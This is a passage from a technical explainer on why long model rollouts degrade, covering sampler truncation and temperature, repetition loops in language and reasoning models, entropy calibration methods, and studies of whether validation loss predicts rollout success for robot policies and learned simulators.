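Recovery probably matters more in the longest tasks. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so an agent must respond to failures to succeed. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that improvements in adapting to errors, reasoning and using tools helped lengthen the horizons in METR's first study. Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to code interpreters, verification and the software around the model. Neither gives experimental evidence of how much each factor contributed.

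If tools are a large part of the explanation, progress should be slower where nothing can check the work automatically. The November update to METR's measurements fits this. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models may have poor judgement in these areas even on short tasks. Either way, a horizon of many hours on software tasks is weak evidence that a model can write a long report without drifting if nobody checks it along the way.

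## Why does restricting the sampler help, and what does it cost?

Unlike the base models that Cao and colleagues measured, chatbots usually run with a restricted sampler, which removes unlikely tokens or lowers their probability. This prevents many derailments, but it also makes some real text unlikely or impossible for the model to write. Too much restriction makes the text repetitive.

### Incoherence and repetition

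In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) documented both failures in GPT-2 Large. They had the model continue 5,000 web page openings for up to 200 tokens with each decoding method, then measured the perplexity of the results under the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Plain sampling gave 22.7, and one sample contained the invented word "umidauda". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gave 1.5, and 74% of its texts ended in a loop (a phrase repeated at least three times). Beam search with 16 candidates had about the same perplexity as greedy decoding, and 29% of its texts ended in a loop.

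*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* uses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time to illustrate why the most probable text is usually not typical. The most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. More than half the time, 20 flips give 13, 14 or 15 heads. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this coin would produce only heads.

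*Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024) describes the same contrast in terms of entropy. When a model reads human text, the entropy of its predictions stays within a narrow, flat band. During generation, sampling methods mostly keep the entropy inside that band, while greedy and beam search push it outside.

### How repetition feeds itself

A loop becomes harder to leave each time it repeats. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition, for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones.

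Models also learn to repeat before they learn much else. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early in training, the model's top prediction was a word already in the prefix at about 90% of positions. This happened on both real and generated prefixes, so the tendency doesn't depend on the model's earlier errors. It weakened with training, but the model was still predicting far too many repeated tokens when its loss on held-out text reached its minimum. Stopping training at that point, as is common, would have left the model prone to loops.

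They then trained the same kind of model on three versions of the data and decoded greedily.

| Training examples | Generated texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia passages | 60% |
| 30 unrelated sentences each | 96% |
| 30 unrelated sentences, with almost no words shared between neighbours | 2% |

Unrelated sentences share many common words, so the second dataset contains more repetition than the first. Removing that repetition nearly eliminated the loops, which suggests that models learn much of their looping from their training data. But the models were very small, and text without repeated words isn't a practical training set.

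Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that even rare loops in the training data can have a large effect. They trained a transformer on random walks through a graph, where each step either moves forward or returns to the start. In one version of the data, 0.1% of the walks did nothing but loop. When the model was trained on that version, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without the looping walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

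A perfect learner would behave the same way. A single loop has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and is certain in a looping walk, so each loop in the prefix multiplies the odds of being in a looping walk by almost five. If the probability of being in a looping walk starts at 1 in 1,000, it rises to about a third after four loops and over 90% after six. The noise mixture described earlier works the same way.

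### Looping in reasoning models

Loops became less common as instruction-tuning data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested open models from 2025 on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. The rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 30% of the time, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped 4% of the time.

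The gap between student and teacher is evidence that imperfect learning causes many of these loops. In one case, the researchers cut off a student's response just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it greedily, and the teacher made progress.

They propose two ways for small learning errors to turn into loops and demonstrate both on a version of the path-star graph. In the first, the right move is hard to learn and an unproductive one is easy. Suppose the training walks take the correct one of five paths 70% of the time and go back to the start the other 30%. A student that can't tell the paths apart splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Going back is then the most probable single move, so greedy decoding goes back every time. The trained transformer reached the goal in 5.5% of its greedy attempts, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

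In the second, all five paths are equally reasonable to try, but the student slightly favours one and still favours it after it has failed. Greedy decoding then tries the same path over and over. Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% at every positive temperature tested. If the student gives one path 25%, another 15% and the other three 20% each, its divergence at that choice is only 0.013 nats.

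Raising the temperature fixes the second case almost completely, but not the first. When the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the transformer at a temperature of 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time. Randomness broke the loop but did not teach the model the right move. Similarly, among real reasoning models, students still wrote longer responses than their teachers at high temperature.

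### Four ways to restrict a sampler

We can compare the usual methods using "So long and thanks for" again, now with a fifth acceptable word. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.50 for "all", 0.30 for "the", 0.14 for "your", 0.05 for "that" and 0.01 for "nothing". The model gets the relative probabilities of these words exactly right, but spreads 2% of its total probability evenly over 2,000 nonsense tokens.

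- **Temperature** raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature τ below 1 favours likely tokens.
- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least p.
- **Min-p** keeps tokens whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

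| Sampler | all | the | your | that | nothing | Nonsense, total | Log loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.20 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.593 | 0.286 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 1.22 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.505 | 0.303 | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.149 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.303 | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

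If every step were like this one and any nonsense token derailed the rollout, 13% of rollouts would last 100 steps under plain sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, 98% would last 100 steps and 79% would last 1,000. The three truncating rules reduce this risk to zero. These four samplers generate better text than plain sampling even though their loss is higher.

The loss is infinite for the last three because −ln 0 is infinite, and "nothing" does follow this phrase 1% of the time. If a rule excludes 1% of the tokens in real text, 63% of real 100-token texts contain at least one token that the rule would never produce, and so do nearly all long texts. Holtzman and colleagues had this problem with a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Top-k and top-p scored close to zero even though people liked the text, so the researchers mixed 10% of the original distribution back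 in when generating text for the score. The high score they report for top-p (0.97, compared with 0.67 for plain sampling) was therefore measured on this mixture.

Top-k and min-p give the same result in the table, but they differ when many words are plausible. If 100 words each have a probability of 0.0098, top-k still keeps four of them, top-p keeps 92, and min-p keeps all 100 while removing the nonsense. When the model is confident enough to give one token a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 removes every alternative, good or bad. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that top-p cuts too much in such low-entropy cases.

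In GPT-2 Large, top-p sampling at 0.95 brought the perplexity of generated text to 13.1, close to the 12.4 for human text, and only 0.36% of texts ended in a loop. Top-k sampling at 40 with a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, gave a perplexity of 3.5 and loops in 9% of texts.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains why truncation can work. Suppose the model never overestimates a token's probability by more than some amount τ (not the temperature here). Then any token it gives more than τ has a true probability above zero. A sampler that keeps only those tokens produces only prefixes that could occur in real text. In the table's example, a threshold just above 0.00001 would remove all the nonsense and keep the token "nothing", which would also lower the loss. Real models don't separate good and bad tokens so neatly, and a possible prefix can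 still be so rare that the model continues it poorly.

### Calibration at the cost of diversity

Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off in the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They compared each base model at temperatures from 1.0 down to 0.8 with its instruction-tuned version. Lower temperatures reduced entropy, bringing it closer to the log loss, but raised the log loss on real text. Entropy and log loss matched at similar temperatures for small and large models, as expected if their entropy rises at similar rates.

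Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised log loss. In Qwen2.5, the effect was stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models ended with entropy below their log loss. Cao and colleagues suggest this is why tuned models can write long, coherent answers even though their base models accumulate errors. The pattern didn't hold in every model family. Tuning seemed to increase Llama 3's calibration error, though the researchers suspect their software tokenized text incorrectly for those models.

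They treat log loss on reference texts as a measure of diversity because it reflects coverage. This interpretation is less certain for tuned models. Tuning teaches a model to write in an assistant's style, so the model may assign a low probability to a Reddit story even if it can still write many different answers.

Restricting the sampler reduces diversity, and how much that matters depends on the task. On a set of grade-school maths problems in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, greedy decoding got 79% right, ahead of top-p at 74% and top-k at 68–72%. Diversity has little value when there is one right answer and one attempt. It matters more when developers use a model's output as training data, or when software picks the best of many draws, since an answer that the sampler excludes will never appear. But diversity isn't enough on its own. In the same paper,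 stories sampled at a temperature of 1.5 were the most varied and almost always gibberish.

### Lowering the temperature of whole texts

The trade-off isn't inevitable in principle. Braverman and colleagues proved that a different kind of temperature can match entropy to log loss without raising the loss. It applies to the probability of a whole text instead of each token:

$$Q_\beta(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1+\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \sum_{x'} Q(x')^{1+\beta}$$

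A β of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a positive β corresponds to a temperature of 1/(1+β). One chooses β to minimise the log loss on real text. The proof that this calibrates the model is short:

1. The adjusted model's log loss is (1+β) times the average of −ln Q(x) over real text, plus ln Z_β.
2. Its slope in β is the average of −ln Q(x) over real text minus the same average over the adjusted model's own texts.
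3. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal.
4. Multiplying both by 1+β and adding ln Z_β turns the first into the adjusted model's log loss and the second into its entropy, so these are equal too.

The loss can't have risen, because β = 0 was one of the options. Braverman and colleagues show that it must fall by an amount that depends on the original gap between entropy and log loss. For GPT-2's gap of 0.95 nats and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.004 nats per token. Correcting a flaw that multiplied the perplexity of generated text by 2.6 might therefore lower the loss only slightly.

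The obstacle is Z_β, a sum over every possible text. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000, there are about 10^4699 of them.

Lowering the temperature at each step isn't a substitute for lowering it over whole texts, because each step then has its own scaling factor, which depends on the prefix. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods generally differ. For example, suppose a text begins with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. At a temperature of 0.5, the per-token method raises the share of A to 69%. The whole-text method lowers it to 18%, since each text that begins with A is individually improbable. The whole-text method can suppress a token that leads to gibberish because it takes into account what follows each token.

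*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) confirms that exact sampling from the whole-text distribution remains intractable. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a position in a finished answer, regenerating everything after it, and using a probabilistic rule to decide whether to keep the change. They found strong gains on reasoning tasks.

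*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had less success with the same method on Qwen3-4B-Base. With an exponent of 4, accuracy on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 was 10%, the same as for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and slightly below greedy decoding. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This shows that a loop can have a high total probability, and that favouring high-probability text too strongly brings repetition back. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the exponent wasn't fitted to match entropy to log loss.

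### Adjusting for future entropy

Cao and colleagues replace the sum over all texts with a prediction of how uncertain the rest of the text will be. Their formula adjusts the probability of each candidate token y:

$$Q_\beta(y \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; Q(y \mid x_{<t})^{1+\beta_t}\, \exp\!\big(-\beta_t\, H(\text{rest of the text} \mid x_{<t},\, y)\big)$$

H is the future entropy, the adjusted model's total entropy over all the tokens that follow y. For small β_t, the formula approximates whole-text temperature. With a positive β_t, it penalises tokens that lead to high-entropy text, even fairly probable ones, but mostly does not penalise rare tokens with normal continuations.

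In the earlier example, suppose 100 tokens remain, and each has 3 nats of entropy after a good word or 7 after a nonsense token. The future entropies are then 300 and 700 nats. With β_t at 0.01, the extra 400 nats multiply the probability of the nonsense token by e^(−4), or about 0.02.

| Method | Nonsense, total | "nothing" | Log loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2% | 0.98% | 1.199 |
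| Temperature 0.7 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.216 |
| Future-entropy adjustment | 0.03% | 0.97% | 1.179 |

The adjustment removes nearly as much nonsense as the lower temperature does, keeps the rare but valid word, and brings the loss almost to its minimum.

To fit the formula, Cao and colleagues work backwards. They choose β for the last token, train a predictor of the entropy that remains after the second-to-last, use it to choose the β before that, and so on to the start. The theorem assumes that an efficient learning procedure can make each predictor accurate to within δ nats on average, on new real prefixes followed by any candidate token. If ε is the largest remaining slope of the loss in any β_t, then

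$$|\text{entropy} - \text{log loss}| \;\le\; 2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\beta_t)\,\varepsilon$$

for whole texts of T tokens, and the log loss is no higher than the original model's.

The assumption is demanding. Ignoring ε, a calibration error of at most 0.1 nats per token requires δ to be 0.05 nats. At the start of a 1,000-token text with 3 nats per token, the quantity to predict is about 3,000 nats, so the predictor must be accurate to one part in 60,000. The guarantee requires this accuracy, though a cruder predictor might still help. The procedure also trains a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token. With 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is 50 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated rollouts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is impractical and present it as evidence that calibration without a loss of diversity is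 possible.

Shorter lookaheads are feasible. Braverman and colleagues adjusted a recurrent model using only the entropy of the next prediction, and the perplexity of its generated text fell by about 20 points. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* looks four tokens ahead and skips candidates that can't be selected, which reduces the work to about four entropy calculations per step. A language model acting as judge preferred its stories to those from min-p 58% of the time, to those from top-k 54% of the time, and to those from top-p 51% of the time. Its stories were also more varied than those from any of the three. It solved 85% of the maths problems, against 79% for greedy decoding. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/82, so the test probably had only 82 problems, and the lead would be five problems.

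The paper says the method suppresses both repetition and gibberish, but its formula can't do both at once, because a positive coefficient favours lower future entropy however low it already is, and a negative one favours higher future entropy. The paper's proof of calibration also covers only real prefixes followed by one token from the model, so it doesn't guarantee that entropy stays level after the model has continued its own text for hundreds of steps.

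## Can validation loss tell which model will hold up in a long rollout?

Developers often choose between several trained models, or between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. They usually pick the one with the lowest validation loss, which also has the smallest divergence from the data. But that divergence is an average over real prefixes, so the model they pick may not suit long rollouts. Most direct tests of this choice come from robotics, where it is easy to score a whole rollout, for example by whether the robot falls.

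### Neighbouring checkpoints that walk and fall

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate a controller for Walker2d, the simulated walking robot mentioned earlier. They made the task as easy as they could. The controller always takes the same action in the same state, the simulator adds no randomness, the networks are large enough to copy the controller exactly, and 900 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each provide enough data.

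Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000-step rollouts fluctuated widely. Among checkpoints a few training steps apart, the reward varied by more than half of its maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. The researchers then took a good checkpoint and a bad one and changed the weights of each in tiny steps along two directions that training might have taken, producing a grid of about 40,000 slightly different networks around each checkpoint. Networks that walked well were right next to ones that walked badly, even though the loss changed almost linearly across the grid.

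The small differences in the weights arise because each training step uses a small random batch of examples (32 in this case), which adds noise to the update. This noise hardly matters one step ahead, but in a rollout, a slightly different action puts the robot in a slightly different position, which changes the next action, and so on. Block and colleagues call this gradient variance amplification.

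Two models with the same loss can behave very differently, even in a simple system. Suppose a robot is 1 cm off balance, and the expert's control multiplies this deviation by 0.999 at each step. Two imitators each make an error equal to 0.5% of the deviation, but in opposite directions.

| Controller | Factor per step | Deviation after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.999 | 0.37 cm |
| Imitator A | 1.004 | 54 cm |
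| Imitator B | 0.994 | 0.002 cm |

On any recorded state, A and B are wrong by the same amount, so no average of the size of their errors can separate them. Yet A falls over and B balances better than the expert. Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the error is at most a fraction δ of the state, the squared loss added up over T steps is at most about Tδ², but the lost reward can be on the order of T(e^{Tδ} − 1), up to constants in both cases. (The length-free guarantee for log loss described earlier doesn't apply, partly because it assumes that training finds the best model available.)

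### What 278 changes to training showed

To find the cause, Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training setup. The table gives results for some of them with a transformer imitator, scaled so that the expert scores 1. The figures cover the middle half of training and are medians of three runs.

| Change to training | Average reward | Gap between best and worst checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
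| None | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| New expert runs at every step, so data never repeat | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10% dropout (randomly switching off units) | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Batches 16 times as large | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Learning rate that shrinks faster | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Averaging the weights | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Most of the swings remained even with unlimited data, which is good evidence that a shortage of data didn't cause them. Changing the size of the network or adding standard regularisation didn't remove them either. The changes that helped all reduce the noise in the weights. Larger batches do this but require a lot of computation, and lowering the learning rate does it but slows learning if done too soon.

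The swings mostly affect checkpoints from the middle of training. The learning rate in these runs shrank to zero, so the noise died away, and nearly all the runs in the table ended with a walker about as good as the expert. The swings are a bigger problem for a developer who stops early or keeps the learning rate constant. With a constant rate and 500 expert runs, the transformer's last checkpoint scored 0.60, while the averaged version of the same network scored 0.97. Rewards swung similarly for Hopper, another simulated robot, but barely varied for a humanoid robot.

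### Why averaging the weights helps

The averaging method keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights at every training step:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here θ stands for the weights and θ̄ for their exponential moving average. With γ = 0.0001, the average reflects roughly the last 10,000 steps. Training continues from θ, and the developer uses θ̄ for rollouts.

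Late in training, noise tends to move the weights back and forth around a good setting, and averaging the weights across checkpoints cancels much of this movement. Block and colleagues analyse a case with a single weight, where the loss rises gradually with distance from the right value but the reward drops sharply beyond a certain distance. Suppose a robot falls if the weight is off by more than 0.05. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot falls with 62% of checkpoints. If averaging cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, it falls with fewer than one in a million averaged checkpoints. The average squared error drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, which looks minor next to any larger source of loss.

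The evidence is weaker for language. Block and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, and had successive checkpoints complete the same story openings greedily. About 5,000 steps into training, one more training step changed 89% of the completions. At 15,000 steps, it still changed 53%. Averaging the weights reduced these figures to 4.9% and 1.1%.

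Greedy decoding makes such changes likely, because a tiny shift in the weights can reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens. If that happened at only 1% of positions, 87% of 200-token completions would change. The changed stories aren't necessarily worse. In one example, a boy and his dog find a ball and either fight over it or share it, depending on the checkpoint, and both versions are fluent. Block and colleagues didn't score the quality of the stories, so their experiment shows that text rollouts are very sensitive to the weights, but not that neighbouring checkpoints produce better or worse stories. Averaging also improved the best perplexity on TinyStories from 2.31 to 2.21, so some of its benefit for language does appear in the validation loss.

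### Choosing a checkpoint for many attempts

Chen and colleagues found that the lowest-loss checkpoint of a single training run can be the wrong choice for a user who can check many answers and needs only one to be right. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the model's divergence from the data kept falling throughout training, but coverage, and with it success within N attempts, could get worse.

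Their coverage profile is the share for which an earlier section gave an upper limit, that of real answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,Q) = \Pr_{x\sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \ge N\right]$$

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the whole answer, and a low value is good. The KL divergence is the average log of the same ratio. An average can improve while the worst cases, which are the answers a user won't get in N attempts, get worse. In the experiments, divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

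Like the squared Hellinger distance, the profile doesn't have to grow with length, because one answer can add only a limited amount, however badly the model predicts it. If a source gives a certain answer to one question in 1,000, and a model is fitted to 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the answer never appears in training. A model that matches the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. This makes the divergence infinite, but the profile is only 0.001 at every N above about 1.

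The same idea explains why training on likelihood tends to produce good coverage. On each training answer that a model fails to cover, its log-likelihood is at least ln N nats lower than the true distribution's. To have the highest likelihood overall, the model would have to make up that difference on the other answers, but no model can exceed the true distribution's likelihood by much except by chance in the sample. The model with the highest likelihood therefore leaves only a small share uncovered, whether the answers are short or long. This argument assumes that the true distribution is among the candidate models and that training finds the most likely one. Chen and colleagues also construct a case in which ordinary gradient descent, after a fixed number of steps, leaves an uncovered share that grows with answer length.

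A developer can't compute the profile without the true probabilities, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead:

1. Compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each held-out answer.
2. For every pair of checkpoints, find the share of answers to which the second gives at least N times as much probability as the first.
3. Score each checkpoint by its largest such share against any rival, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest score.

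For example, suppose a later checkpoint gives 950 of 1,000 held-out answers 1 nat more log probability than an earlier one does, and the other 50 answers 15 nats less. Its loss is lower by 0.2 nats per answer, so validation loss favours it. In a tournament with N = 100, where the lower score wins, the later checkpoint scores 5% and the earlier one wins with zero. The earlier checkpoint is the right choice for a user with many attempts, because it needs only about 2.7 times as many attempts as the later one on the 950 answers, while the later one needs about 3.3 million times as many on the other 50.

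In the graph experiments, the tournament chose checkpoints that succeeded more often within N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. The tournament's guarantee also holds when no candidate matches the data exactly. Like the ρ-estimator described earlier, the tournament limits how much one bad answer can count.

However, the tournament doesn't test the quality of long rollouts when the user takes only one. The mixture that writes noise 99% of the time gives every real text at least a hundredth of its true probability, so its coverage profile is zero for every N above 100, even though almost all its rollouts are noise.

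### A robot arm that never moved

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested policies on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) on 12 to 200 demonstrations. For 82 checkpoints, the study compared the error of the predicted actions on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 rollouts.

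Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often. For ACT, the rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher success rate. But both measures improve with more demonstrations. When Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on the number of demonstrations, the expected correlation was −0.89. Among ACT checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlation was +0.28, which is within the range of chance. Knowing the error therefore didn't help predict success beyond what the amount of training data already predicted.

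Across kinds of policy, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on its next 24 actions and ACT on its next 100, and errors grow further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both plan 50 actions at a time. The table gives their results with 200 demonstrations.

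| | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all rollouts | 38% | 73% |
| Success in rollouts where the arm moved | 71% | 73% |

Almost the whole difference comes from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. The Diffusion Policy version with the lowest error failed the same way in 96% of its rollouts. Recordings begin with a short pause before the demonstrator moves, during which the correct prediction is to hold still. A policy that holds still sees the same picture at the next step and holds still again, much like a language model stuck in a loop. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually.

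Cutting the pause out of the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, although its validation scores got slightly worse. The two versions were scored on different frames, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Some of the failures came from a change in conditions rather than from feedback. The room was darker than during the recordings, and in brighter light the original Diffusion Policy started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50.

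Cowling also tried weight averaging. Two Diffusion Policy models trained with it started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for two trained without it, while their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by at most 1.5%. Cowling compared only two pairs of separately trained models, so the difference in rollouts may be ordinary variation between training runs. Averaging made no difference to π0.5 or to the Diffusion Policy models trained without the pause.

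For some of these policies, the training loss isn't even a good guide to one-step accuracy. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this. On held-out data, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. An autoregressive language model doesn't have this problem, because its loss directly measures the next-token probabilities it samples from.

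### Better at one step, worse at 368

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a world model that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts 45 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, 50 times per simulated second. Singh rebuilt it and trained it in different ways on ten recorded episodes, holding each episode out once.

On all ten held-out episodes, training the network on its own 8-step rollouts gave a lower error at 368 steps than teacher forcing did. If the two methods were equally good, all ten episodes would favor the same one only about once in 500 tries. One step ahead, teacher forcing had about 10% less error, though it did better on only six of the ten episodes. After 29 steps, the teacher-forced network became less accurate than a forecast of no change.

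The reversal comes from how each network's own errors evolve. Singh started two copies of a network from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands, and measured how quickly their states diverged.

| Steps predicted per training example | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of a small difference, per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

Networks trained one or two steps ahead amplify small errors, and networks trained on eight or more of their own steps damp them. A simple formula shows what follows. Let b be the new error at each step and g the factor by which old error grows. After T steps, the total is

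$$e_T = b\,\frac{g^T-1}{g-1}$$

At 50 steps per second, a growth rate of +0.61 gives g = 1.012, and −0.43 gives g = 0.991. One step ahead, the one-step-trained network's error was 0.86 times that of the 8-step-trained network, so we can set b to 0.86 for the one-step-trained network and 1 for the other. The table compares the ratio of their errors calculated from the formula with the ratio Singh measured.

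| Steps | Ratio by the formula | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 368 | 55 | 5.4 |

The formula reproduces the reversal but not its size. It far overshoots at 368 steps because errors in joint angles are bounded and stop growing exponentially once they are large.

Teacher forcing doesn't train the network to damp its own errors, because those errors never appear in its training inputs. However, the growth rate of small errors isn't a reliable test by itself. The developers' released version of the network has a growth rate of +0.70 and still makes accurate forecasts, perhaps because it trained on about 750 times as much data. A network can also damp its errors but settle on the wrong answer. Of the 17 networks that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 did not amplify small errors.

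### Accurate simulators in which no policy learns to walk

Even a model that is accurate over long rollouts may not suit the user's purpose. In model-based control, world models are used to choose actions or train policies, and a model that predicts more accurately does not always work better for these purposes. Researchers call this objective mismatch. Prediction error is averaged over recorded situations, but training pushes a policy towards whatever the simulator rewards. The policy therefore tends to reach situations that are missing from the recordings and where the simulator's errors work in its favour.

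Singh tested this by training policies inside 33 simulators and running them in a separate physics model. The released simulator produced policies that walked, though they fell often. Singh then made 18 copies of it and briefly trained them further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted that physics more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were all among those 13, as were the three with the lowest eight-step error.

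Some of the simulator networks that Singh trained from scratch almost never predicted a fall, because the recordings contain none. Policies trained in these simulators fell in every rollout in the physics model. As with the arm that never moved, the held-out data contain no example of the failure.

The best low-compute check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator, and measure how well it followed its commands. Two versions of this check produced rankings of the 19 simulators that correlated at about 0.8 with the quality of the policies trained in them. However, all 19 were derived from the simulator used to train the known policy, so the check may only measure how much each one has changed from that original.

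### When the loss is enough

Validation loss is most useful for comparing models that share a training recipe and differ a lot. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100, and its error on held-out demonstrations also fell. Singh compressed trained simulators by rounding or removing some of their weights, and the correlation between the compressed copies' one-step and 100-step errors was 0.89. Among 57 simulators trained in different ways, the correlation was −0.50, so those with lower one-step error tended to have higher 100-step error.

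Even within one recipe, validation loss can understate how much a change harms long rollouts. After Singh removed 30% of a simulator's weights, the simulator kept 90% of its advantage over a no-change forecast at one step and 39% at 100 steps, and by 368 steps it was worse than that forecast. If the aim is accurate rollouts, measuring the error eight steps ahead is an improvement that takes little extra computation. The eight-step error had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.95 with the 100-step error in every group of simulators, including those with other kinds of network.

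Developers can also use loss to find broken training runs and decide when to stop training. Cowling recommends action error for both. But developers have to run rollouts to choose between training methods, kinds of model, or checkpoints with nearly equal loss. They also have to run them whenever the likely failures can't appear in recorded data.

None of these studies compares the validation loss of large language models with the quality of their long texts, so we don't know how often the model with the lower loss writes worse long texts. The robot tasks also have a sharp line between success and failure, which most writing lacks. Where a small mistake does no lasting harm, the loss should be a better guide than it was for Walker2d.

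### How many rollouts separate two models

Loss is a precise measurement because every token or video frame contributes to it. Cowling's error figures, for example, average over 13,372 frames. A rollout scored as a success or failure contributes only one data point. If a policy succeeds in 5 of 10 rollouts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 24% to 76%.

For two models with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts that each one needs is about

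$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| True success rates | Rollouts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,670 |

Ten rollouts per model can reliably distinguish two models only if their success rates differ by more than about 50 percentage points. That is enough to detect a policy that never moves the robot arm, but not to choose between two good policies. Running both models from the same starting points can reduce the number of rollouts needed, because only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. Suppose only the first model succeeds in 12% of cases, and only the second succeeds in 2%. About 110 pairs of rollouts are then enough to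 detect the 10-point difference, instead of 385 separate rollouts for each model.

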